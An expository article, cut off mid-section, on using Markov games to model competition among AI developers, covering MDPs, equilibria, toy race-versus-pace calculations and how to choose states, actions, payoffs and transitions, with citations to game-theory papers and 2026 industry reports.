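# Markov games as a model of competition among AI developers

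## From one decision-maker to several: what a Markov game is

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a shared situation. In each period, every player picks an action. The current situation and the players' actions together determine what each player earns in that period and the probability of each possible situation in the next. Researchers have used the model to study advertising and pricing, fisheries, inspections and game-playing programs, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

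Competition among AI developers has the same structure. When a company trains a stronger system, holds one back for more safety testing, or publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), the choice affects both its own income and the situation in which its competitors choose next. A Markov game describes this precisely enough to allow calculation. It combines two simpler models, the Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker acts over many periods, and the one-shot game, in which several decision-makers each act once.

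### One decision-maker, many periods

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition kernel P and a reward function r. A state is a summary of the past that is enough to give the odds of what follows, given the action taken; the word "Markov" refers to this property. The kernel is the rule for those odds: P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the decision-maker takes action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) arrives at once. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the decision-maker wants the policy with the largest expected value of

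r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t periods from now. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts.

An action that pays well today may lead to a bad state tomorrow, so choosing the largest immediate reward is in general a mistake. The Bellman equation handles the trade-off. Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the discounted reward that the decision-maker can expect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Then

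V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

In words, the value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the states that may come next. V appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration solves it by starting with any guess at V, putting it into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. The guesses converge to the true values, and the best policy is then to take in each state the action that attains the maximum. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary (the same rule in every period) and deterministic (no randomising), a result that Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the basis of most work on single-agent learning.

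In a toy example with invented numbers, a lone developer is either in business or has caused a catastrophe that ends all payoffs. The catastrophe is an absorbing state, one with no way out. Each period the developer can race, developing at full speed, and earn 3 at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Or it can pace, holding capability back to what its safety work can support, and earn 2 at a 2 percent risk. If γ is 0.9, pacing forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 16.9, and racing forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.90), or about 15.8, so this developer should pace.

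Racing gains the developer 1 today but adds 8 percentage points to the chance of losing everything that comes after. With γ at 0.9, racing is better only if 0.9 × 0.08 × V is less than 1, where V is the value of the future, so V must be below about 13.9. A more impatient developer, with γ at 0.5, would get 5.5 from racing and 3.9 from pacing, so it would race. Weighing today's gain against the added risk to the future also works when there is a rival.

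### Several decision-makers, one period

In a one-shot game, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices, and a table gives every player's payoff for each combination of actions. Bowling and Veloso use matching pennies as their example. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Player 1 takes a dollar from Player 2, and if they differ, Player 1 pays Player 2 a dollar. Player 1's best choice therefore depends on what Player 2 shows.

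Game theorists therefore define good play relative to the opponents. A best response is a strategy that does as well as any other against given strategies of the rivals. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability one half, because heads and tails then both earn zero on average. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that an equilibrium always exists if players may randomise, and it has been the default solution concept ever since (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*).

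An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, which applies stochastic games to farming, gives a version with numbers. Two suspects may each confess or keep quiet. If both confess, each gets a sentence of 4, and if both keep quiet, each gets 0.5. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets 6. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight times as long as if both had kept quiet.

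### The definition

Put a payoff table in every state of an MDP, let the players' combined choice move the state, and the result is a Markov game. Formally it consists of

- players i = 1, …, n;
- a set of states S;
- for each player a set of actions Aᵢ, so that a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action per player;
- a transition kernel P(s′|s,a), the probability of next state s′ given state s and joint action a;
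- for each player a payoff rᵢ(s,a);
- a discount factor γ.

One period runs as follows. All players observe the state s. Each picks an action, at the same time as the others. The joint action is now complete, and player i receives rᵢ(s,a). Chance then draws the next state s′ with the probabilities P(·|s,a), and the players face whatever payoff table belongs to s′. (Real developers observe a good deal less than the full state, a complication that calls for an extension of the model.)

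A Markov policy πᵢ for player i looks only at the current state: πᵢ(aᵢ|s) is the probability that player i takes aᵢ in s. If the players randomise independently, the joint action a has probability π(a|s), the product of the individual probabilities, and player i's value under the policy profile π satisfies

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′) ].

There is one such equation for each player and state. The formula looks like the Bellman equation without the maximum. Because it has no maximum, it gives what a player gets when everyone behaves in a stated way, but doesn't determine whether anyone should behave that way.

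The toy developer, A, now has a competitor, B. If one races while the other paces, the racer takes some of the other's business. Each racer adds 8 percentage points to their shared risk of catastrophe.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A earns 2, B earns 2; risk 2% | A earns 1, B earns 3; risk 10% |
| A races | A earns 3, B earns 1; risk 10% | A earns 2, B earns 2; risk 18% |

MDPs and repeated games are both special cases of Markov games. With n = 1, the joint action is the one player's action, each table shrinks to a list, and the definition is that of an MDP. The game is still an MDP if there is a second player who has no real choices, as Hoffman and Karp remarked in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966). With a single state, the same table comes back every period, so the game is a repeated game. If the players also use stationary policies, player i's value is that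 player's average payoff per period divided by 1 − γ. A repeated game leaves out too much to model AI development. It can represent grudges and promises, because players may remember what happened, but it cannot represent a technical lead, a stock of published models or a catastrophe, because nothing the players do changes the table.

### Shapley and Littman

The model dates from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), in which two players with exactly opposed interests, A and B, move among N positions. At each position they choose independently, and B pays A an amount that depends on the position and both choices (a negative amount is a payment from A to B). The game then stops or moves to another position, with probabilities that also depend on the position and both choices. Shapley proved that each position has exactly one value, which is the average total payment that A can guarantee receiving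 and B can prevent A from exceeding. He also proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

The proof requires the game to have some chance of stopping at every step. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the steps. Let δ be the smallest of the stopping chances and M the largest payment. Play survives t steps with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, so the expected total cannot exceed M/δ, even though a particular game may run for a long time. We then update a guess at the values, much as in value iteration. For each position, we build a one-shot game whose entries are the payment now plus the expected value of the positions that may follow, and we use the value of that game as the new guess. Each round of updating multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most 1 − δ. The update leaves a solution unchanged, but it would bring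 two different solutions closer together, so there can be only one.

*Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink later extended the proof that a stationary equilibrium exists to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Such an equilibrium is called a Markov perfect equilibrium. It is a profile of Markov policies in which each policy is a best response to the others from every state.

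In 1994, four decades after Shapley, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* proposed the model for reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it collects. Littman objected that MDPs can include other agents only as part of the environment, with behaviour fixed in advance. He replaced Shapley's stopping chance with a discount factor, γ, and noted that it can be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Like Shapley, he considered only two players with opposed interests, and he acknowledged that this restriction rules out cooperation. The restriction is serious for AI developers because a catastrophe that ends all payoffs is a loss to everybody. One developer's loss is therefore not always another's gain, and Shapley's guarantee of a single value does not cover their game.

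### What a second player changes

The most obvious difference from an MDP is that the consequences of a player's action also depend on what the other players do. In the toy game, pacing earned the lone developer 2 at a 2 percent risk. With B in the market, pacing still earns A 2 at a 2 percent risk if B also paces, but only 1 at a 10 percent risk if B races. As long as B races, A cannot get the risk below 10 percent by pacing.

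A policy is therefore optimal only relative to the rivals' policies. If B always paces, A is in the same position as the lone developer, and pacing beats racing by 16.9 to 15.8. If B always races, pacing earns A 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.90), about 5.3, and racing earns it 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.82), about 7.6. The threshold of 13.9 explains the switch. In both cases, racing gains A 1 today and adds 8 percentage points to the risk, but when B races, A's future is worth less than 13.9, so the immediate gain outweighs the added risk.

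Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray make the same point with traffic in *Sequential Problems*, a chapter of their 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*. Commuters choose among roads, and each additional car slows a road down. A modeller who knows only that each driver wants a short trip cannot predict which road each will take, and without that prediction there is no MDP to solve.

For games of pure opposition, Littman resolves this by judging each policy against its worst-case opponent and choosing the policy whose worst case is best. This rule is doubtful for competition between developers. In the toy game it selects racing, since racing guarantees 7.6 and pacing only 5.3. But B wants to earn money, not to ruin A, so planning for the most harmful B may give up the better outcome for no reason.

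Once the rivals' policies are fixed, however, the single-agent theory comes back. The derivation, which follows *Sequential Problems*, is short. Suppose every rival j uses a stationary Markov policy πⱼ. In state s player i takes action aᵢ, and the rivals, choosing independently, play the combination a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s), the product of their individual probabilities. For each combination the game's kernel gives the odds of the next state. Player i does not know which combination will come up, so the odds that it faces are the average,

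Pᵢ(s′|s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s′|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

and its expected payoff is the corresponding average,

Rᵢ(s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) rᵢ(s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all the rivals' combinations a₋ᵢ. Both left-hand sides depend only on the state and on player i's own action. Together with S, Aᵢ and γ they make up an ordinary MDP, and the optimal policies of this MDP are player i's best responses.

Suppose B races half the time. If A paces, it earns 1.5 on average at an average risk of 6 percent, which is worth about 9.7. If A races, it earns 2.5 on average at an average risk of 14 percent, which is worth about 11.1, so A should race. Repeating the calculation for other frequencies shows that A should race whenever B does so in more than about 18 percent of periods, so racing can be the better policy even against a competitor that usually paces.

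The reduction requires that rivals look only at the current state and follow the same rule over time. Suppose instead that B paces until it catches A racing, and then races forever. The odds A faces then depend on what A did in the past, so A's problem is an MDP again only if the state is expanded to include that history.

Unlike the decision-maker in an MDP, players in a Markov game may also need to randomise. A player whose rivals' policies are fixed faces an MDP, and every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. But randomising may be necessary for all the players' policies to be best responses to one another. In matching pennies, for example, no two deterministic choices are best responses to each other, because the losing player always wants to switch.

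Littman used a small soccer game to show how predictable play fails. Two players move at the same time on a four-by-five grid. A defender blocks by standing where the attacker wants to go, so an attacker who always makes the same move in a given position never gets past a defender who has learned that move. Littman trained two policies by Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that settles on one action per state, and two by his own minimax-Q, which looks for the random mixture of actions with the best worst case. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learned policies won no games against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 percent, whereas a perfect policy should have broken even. Littman attributed the shortfall to incomplete training. It is less clear how much of this applies to AI developers, since unpredictability matters most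 when interests are directly opposed. The toy game has an equilibrium without randomization, in which both developers pace.

Both developers racing is also an equilibrium. A state has a single value in an MDP or in one of Shapley's games, but here the value of being in business depends on the equilibrium. To each developer it is 16.9 in the pacing equilibrium, 7.6 in the racing equilibrium, and 13.9 in another equilibrium where each races in about 18 percent of periods. The technology, the payoffs and the firms' patience are the same in all three. The equilibria differ in what each firm expects the other to do, which the definition of the game does not determine. Even games in which all players have identical payoffs may have equilibria with different values, as Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) note in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*. They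 also note that value iteration in such games may lose the shrinking property on which Shapley's proof depends. Bowling and Veloso point out that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states, and that an equilibrium policy gives its user no assurance unless everyone else is playing the same equilibrium. Anyone who uses a Markov game to argue that developers will or will not race therefore has to say which equilibrium they mean and why the players would end up in it.

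They may not find their way to one by experience, because a learner's environment changes as its rivals learn. Suppose A has watched for years and has correctly estimated that pacing carries a 2 percent risk. Then B, which has also been learning, starts to race. The same action in the same state now carries a 10 percent risk, and A's records no longer apply. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the environment does not change in this way. Littman observed that training two Q-learners against each other has no mathematical justification and that in practice both tend to stop improving too early. He also reported that it sometimes works very well. In his soccer game, the policy from such a pairing won 76.3 percent of its games against a hand-built opponent, while a Q-learner that had practised against random moves won 26.1 percent. After examining the two policies closely, he concluded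 that the difference was luck.

Later work has made the difficulty more precise without removing it. Milionis and colleagues proved that no adjustment rule that meets a few reasonable conditions leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Learners can still approach an equilibrium in particular classes of games. Donmez and colleagues prove this for two players with opposed interests and for any number of players with identical interests, when each learner keeps a quickly updated estimate of its actions' current payoffs and a slowly updated estimate of each state's long-run value. The remaining error depends on how much the learners experiment. AI developers fit neither class, because they compete for customers but share the risk of a catastrophe.

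## The players, the state, the actions and the payoffs

The toy game had two identical developers, a choice between racing and pacing, and only one state in which any developer was still in business. A model of the actual industry needs a fuller account of who the players are, what the state records, what a player can do in one period, and what each player wants. Conclusions about racing or releasing weights depend heavily on these modeling choices.

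### Three kinds of developer

A frontier lab is a developer at or near the highest capability that sells access to its models and keeps the weights closed. Customers send requests through an API (application programming interface) to servers the lab controls, so the lab can charge for use and cut a customer off. Anthropic is a clear example. A May 2026 table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Anthropic's Claude models under API access. In most game models of AI competition, a frontier lab seeks profit.

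An open-source project releases its models for others to run and modify. Some projects release only the weights, while a fully open project also releases its training code and data, so outsiders can repeat the training as well as adapt the model. The same table lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as open weights without restrictions. This label covers only the weights and the licence, so the developers may or may not have released code and data too. A developer that publishes weights gives up some income from access, since others can run the model too, so it must expect some other gain. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) lists bug fixes, improvements and technical extensions from the wider community, and a better reputation, which helps with recruitment.

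A hybrid developer releases the weights of some models and keeps others closed. Meta did both within one week of October 2026. On 12 October it began selling access to the Muse Wonder series, its most capable models according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). API access costs $4 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and $20 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. On 15 October Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that the model was an existing product. In August, Meta had also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that it was trained on the outputs of a larger model (Hugging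 Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). Meta therefore currently charges for its newest models and gives away an older one and a small one.

The boundaries between the three kinds are a modelling choice, and firms cross them. Meta, which had built its name in AI on the open Llama models, launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break with Llama, but six months later a version of Muse Spark was open. Under a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI and Google are hybrids too, because they have published gpt-oss and Gemma respectively. But OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150.0. Treating OpenAI as a closed lab therefore does little harm in a study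 of the race at the frontier, but it would make a study of why developers release weights leave out the behaviour it is trying to explain.

A modeller can represent the kinds of developer in two ways. The first is to restrict their actions, so that a frontier lab has no option to release its models openly. This keeps the game small, but it rules out a change of course like Meta's. The second is to give all developers the same options but different payoffs. "Hybrid" then describes what a player does in equilibrium, and the player may stop being hybrid when its situation changes. The second way is better suited to questions about openness, but the modeller has to know much more about what developers want.

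The modeller also chooses who counts as a single player. Mladenovic and colleagues refer to "AI development teams", which may be companies or countries. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms and suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A country that contains several rival labs is a single player only if someone can decide for all of them.

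### What the state has to record

The state should contain enough information that, once we know it and the joint action, knowing the past doesn't help us predict what comes next. Suppose the state records only the capability of each developer, and both are at level 10. A level 10 system may be well understood if safety researchers have been working for five years, but may not be if they started last year. The risk of a catastrophe differs between the two cases, so knowing the past would improve our prediction. We fix this by adding the relevant feature of the past, here the level of safety knowledge, to the state. Similarly, if a large model takes three periods to train, a developer that started two periods ago is about to move up a level while one that started today is not, so the state must also record the time left in each training run.

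A modeller can always pass the test by putting the whole history into the state, but then no state ever repeats, and methods that solve a game state by state are no help. The modeller therefore looks for the shortest list of variables that passes. The state must also contain enough to determine the payoffs, which is a separate requirement because a variable may affect income without affecting what happens next.

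In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state consists of three numbers: the firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂, and a safety threshold, X. (Aᵢ stood for a set of actions earlier, but here it is firm i's capability.) Capability up to X carries no risk of disaster. From these numbers they calculate D, how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and G, the gap between the two firms' capabilities. Both firms share the same threshold, which rises at a constant rate whatever they do. Where developers keep their safety research to themselves, a model would need a separate threshold for each.

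Capability may also need more than one number. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives each developer a separate level for every field in which models compete, such as mathematics, coding and science. It uses data from LM Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, and from OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many models. It finds that developers improve more in the fields where they lag, yet keep their particular strengths. A single number hides this pattern, but whether that matters depends on what the game is used to study. A coding specialist and a science specialist might compete less for customers than their equal averages suggest. For the risk of a catastrophe, one dangerous skill may count for more than the average.

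Compute, the stock of chips that a developer can use, belongs in the state if it limits how fast capability can grow. A firm that has just doubled its data centres will progress faster next year than a firm with the same model and no new chips. Fudenberg and Koh leave compute out by giving both firms the same maximum rate of progress at all times, an assumption that is hard to defend when one of the players is a small open-source project.

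The state should include the stock of released weights, which is easy to overlook. Mladenovic and colleagues do not need it because their game ends after each developer chooses once and each release helps the others once. In a Markov game, a released model is still available in the next period, and developers who did not exist when it was released can build on it. If the state leaves out the stock, knowing whether anyone has ever published a strong model will improve predictions made from the state alone. A simple way to record the stock is by the capability of the best model with public weights, assuming nobody would choose to start from a worse one.

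### Measuring a gap

The gap between open and closed models is one of the few candidate variables that anyone has measured repeatedly. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 ECI points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

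The rule for "caught up" favors the open models. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than that of the model it is catching, the lag grows by half, to six months. Epoch AI adds two reasons to think that the true gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private benchmarks could overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use open models through outside providers, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the original.

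The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on a version of the index for cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two estimates are some months apart, so part of the difference may be a change over time. Still, a modeller interested in cyberattacks has little reason to use the four-month figure.

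Months are easier to grasp than index points, but a lag in months is a poor state variable because it fails the test. GPT-5 (August 2025) has an ECI score of 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) has 153.5. Suppose an open model improves from the first score to the second. To find its new lag, we have to look up when the closed frontier reached 153.5, because we can't calculate the new lag from the old one and the size of the improvement. We can calculate the new gap in points from the old gap and the improvements on both sides. The lag also grows by a month every month if all developers stop work, while the gap in points stays the same.

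To use the gap in a game with finitely many states, we divide its scale into levels. With 5-point levels, the average gap of 8 falls in the second level (5 to 10), but the confidence interval extends into the third. Narrower levels would add states and make the model look more precise than the measurement it is based on.

### How quickly the states multiply

If each of n developers can be at one of L capability levels, there are Lⁿ combinations.

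| Capability levels | 2 developers | 3 developers | 6 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 729 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each added variable multiplies the number of states. With three developers, five capability levels for each and four levels of shared safety knowledge, the game has 500 states, or 501 with the catastrophe. Adding five levels for the best released model raises the 500 to at most 2,500, and adding three levels of compute for each developer raises that to at most 67,500. If capability were split into three fields with five levels each, as Raman and colleagues' approach would suggest, the three developers' capabilities alone would have 5⁹ combinations, or nearly two million.

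*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic treatment of responsible AI release, has the same difficulty with only two players. A defender and an adversary each work through a set of vulnerabilities, and the state records each player's progress on each vulnerability. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of vulnerabilities, so the paper limits how many vulnerabilities the game includes.

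Some of this growth can be avoided if developers are interchangeable. It then makes no difference which of them is ahead, so the 125 combinations for three developers at five levels shrink to 35. *Kant-Q* (2026), which proposes a learning algorithm for games of this kind, requires that swapping the players' actions only swaps their payoffs, and that the odds of the next state have the same symmetry. The reduction does not apply to a model that distinguishes a frontier lab, a hybrid and an open-source project, because these are not interchangeable.

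Recording the gaps between developers' capability levels, instead of the levels themselves, also reduces the number of states. This works if adding the same amount to every developer's capability and to the safety threshold leaves every choice unchanged. Three developers on a five-level scale have only 61 possible patterns of gaps, and the distance D then replaces the safety level. Fudenberg and Koh's game has this property because of the profit function they chose.

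### What a developer can do

The most common action in these models is the speed of research. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm controls nothing else in their game. Safety advances at its own rate, so a firm can wait for it but cannot speed it up by moving researchers over from capabilities.

Other models make the choice between speed and safety part of the action. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race game from Domingos and Han. In every round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and has a cost, while Unsafe development moves it forward by 1.5 and raises its risk of a setback. A finer version would let a developer choose what share of its staff and chips goes to safety. This choice could then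 affect the stock of safety knowledge available to all developers, so one developer's safety work would partly benefit its rivals.

The third action is to release weights or withhold them. In Mladenovic and colleagues' basic model, a developer chooses either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). In their extended model it may also choose any value in between, and they give open weights as an example of partial openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) also lets developers choose a level of openness, in a two-period game where the first developer's early choices determine whether it can win the second period. Meta's releases suggest that a graded choice is more realistic. Muse Glimmer came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whereas Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, which has limited commercial terms and lets many developers use the model for free. A rival can learn from both models,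 but may face more restrictions on selling what it builds with Muse Spark Open.

Suppose each developer chooses among three speeds, three safety shares, and release or no release. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions for one developer and 18³ = 5,832 joint actions for three. The transition kernel contains a probability distribution over next states for each joint action in each state, so the game with 500 states requires 2,916,000 distributions. Fixing each developer's kind in advance reduces the number of joint actions. If the frontier lab never releases and the open-source project always does, each has 9 actions and only the hybrid has 18, which leaves 1,458 joint actions.

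### What a developer wants

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0,

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The coefficient α determines how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from the rival's. Because the function is exponential, both effects are proportional. One more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by e^α, whether the profit is large or small, and one more unit for the rival multiplies it by e^(−β).

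Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 (invented values), and both firms start at capability 0 with a profit of 1. If firm 1 alone advances by one unit, its profit rises to 1.65 and firm 2's falls to 0.74. If both advance by one unit, each earns 1.22. Both gain because α > β, which means that better AI enlarges the market by more than the rival takes away. The firms therefore have a common interest in progress, as well as a conflict over who makes it.

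Adding the same amount c to both capabilities multiplies both profits by the same factor, exp((α − β)c). Multiplying all of a firm's future profits by one number doesn't change which of its policies is best, and this is why the overall level of capability can drop out of the state. Fudenberg and Koh say that they chose the form to simplify the analysis. It has a price. Profit never levels off, however capable the models become, and the model needs a separate condition to keep the total finite. Two firms that race side by side see their profits grow at the rate α − β, so the discount rate must be higher than that. (The discount rate, which they call r, does the work of γ in continuous time: a profit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its amount.)

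A disaster affects the two firms only by permanently ending their profits. Each firm's loss therefore depends on the future profits it expected. If firm 1 is two units ahead, with capabilities of 2 and 0, it earns 2.72 and firm 2 earns 0.55, so at that moment the leader has about five times as much to lose. The payoffs exclude harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about some of that harm.

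They also assume that development has no direct cost. This is a strong simplification, because Meta expects to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026, according to Engadget. A firm that must spend more to develop faster has a reason to slow down even when there is no risk of disaster.

A different approach makes the payoff depend only on relative position. Mladenovic and colleagues first calculate the position that developer i reaches,

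μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ,

where the sum runs over its rivals. Here dᵢ is the position that it reaches by its own work, aᵢ is its degree of openness, δᵢ is what it gains from the community by opening its model, and Δⱼᵢ is the spillover, the amount that it gains if rival j opens one. The payoff is then μᵢ minus the position of the best rival. If developer 1 stands at 12 and developer 2 at 10, their payoffs are 2 and −2, and they remain so if both advance by a unit, or by a hundred. With two developers the payoffs always add up to zero, as in the games that Shapley and Littman studied.

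If a catastrophe ends all payoffs, as in the toy game, a purely relative payoff can make a developer that is behind better off when the catastrophe happens. Suppose developer 2 expects to stay two units behind. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, but after a catastrophe it would be worth 0. Mladenovic and colleagues have no catastrophe in their model, and using their payoff in a game that has one would require adding a large explicit loss for the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh avoid the problem by using an exponential, which is always positive, so even a firm far behind has something to lose.

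Raman and colleagues' payoff is also relative, but a developer can always keep it from falling below zero. A developer earns its average chance of beating a rival in a comparison between their models, weighted over the fields, minus the cost of its investment. That chance is never negative, so a developer that invests nothing gets at least zero. They offer this as a simplified account of competition and do not claim that developers actually try to top a leaderboard. With two developers, the chances of winning add up to one, so investment cannot raise the total and only costs money. Two equal developers who both spend heavily each win half the time, just as they would if neither had spent anything.

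Some payoffs come all at once. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse*, the company with the most progress when the race ends wins a prize, which tied leaders share. The companies do not know how many rounds the race will last. If it ends after ten, a company that always chose Safe has advanced by 10 steps and a company that chose Unsafe once has advanced by 10.5, so the second company wins the whole prize, just as it would with a lead of five steps. With Fudenberg and Koh's profit function, a small lead brings a small advantage. Which model is more realistic depends on whether the first developer to reach some level of AI could shut the others out, which nobody has been able to observe.

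Each company also earns income in every round. If both choose Safe, they get 1.0 each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2.0 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore adds 1.4 to a company's own income and takes 0.4 from its rival's, whatever the rival does. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, income alone gives the companies no reason to hold back together, since both earn more when neither does, so the reason has to come from the risk. Here each company's risk is private, so a reckless company endangers only itself, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster also harms a careful rival.

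Reputation and mission are the hardest payoffs to quantify. Mladenovic and colleagues include reputation in δᵢ, because it attracts better recruits and so leads to more progress. A mission would need its own term. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for distributing advanced AI widely. We could model this as a bonus Meta receives whenever it publishes weights. But a large enough bonus would fit any release by any company, so it explains little if the modeller sets it after seeing what the company did. Choices in which money and mission conflict are more informative. Meta opened Muse Spark but kept charging for Muse Wonder, which suggests that whatever value it places on openness did not outweigh the income from its best model.

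## Transition dynamics: how joint actions change the state

A developer's choice affects the future through the transition kernel. In a model of AI development, the kernel combines each developer's own research, imitation, the growth of safety knowledge and the chance of a catastrophe. The effect of one developer's action on each of these depends on what the others do.

### The frontier as a maximum

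In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on D, the distance of the capability frontier (the higher of the two firms' capabilities) above the safety threshold. A firm's capability grows at speed 1 when it races and 0 when it pauses, and the threshold rises at a speed g between the two. While one firm is ahead, D changes at the leader's speed minus g, so it grows when the leader races and shrinks when the leader pauses. The gap between the firms, G, changes at the leader's speed minus the follower's.

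| | Change in D per year | Change in G per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 1 − g | 0 |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 1 − g | +1 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | −g | −1 |
| Both pause | −g | 0 |

The leader alone controls the risk until the follower catches up, because the follower's speed doesn't affect D before then. Suppose g is 0.5, the firms' capabilities are 6 and 4, and the threshold is at 5, so D is 1 and G is 2. The leader pauses and the follower races. After two years, both firms and the threshold are at 6, and D is 0. If the follower keeps racing, it becomes the new leader and D starts to rise again, even though the first firm is still pausing. After four years, D is back at 1, whereas it would be −1 if both firms had paused.

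When the firms are level, D changes at the faster firm's speed minus g, so one firm's pause does not improve safety if the other races.

### Catching up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower learns nothing from the leader, so the gap between them never changes if both firms race. Economists who study innovation usually allow for imitation. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) modelled industries in which a lagging firm must catch up with the leading technology before it can compete for the lead.

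Lecture slides by Acemoglu (2016), *Competition, Policy and Innovation*, write down a transition kernel for a race of this kind. Suppose firm i is n steps ahead of firm j. Over a short time Δt, three things can happen:

- the lead grows by one step, with probability of about xᵢΔt;
- the lead disappears, with probability of about (xⱼ + ηₙ)Δt;
- the lead stays as it is, with the remaining probability.

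Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the rates at which the two firms innovate, and ηₙ is the rate at which a follower n steps behind copies the leader. If firm i leads and xᵢ is 0.6 a year, xⱼ is 0.36 and ηₙ is 0.24 (invented values), then in any month the lead has a 5 percent chance of growing and a 5 percent chance of disappearing. If the follower gives up its own research, the chance that the lead disappears falls to 2 percent, all of it from copying.

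A simpler rule leaves out chance and closes the gap gradually. *Power Game* models of this type let the gap shrink by a fixed share in every period, as in *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft about two AI laboratories:

G′ = (1 − μ)G + x₁ − x₂.

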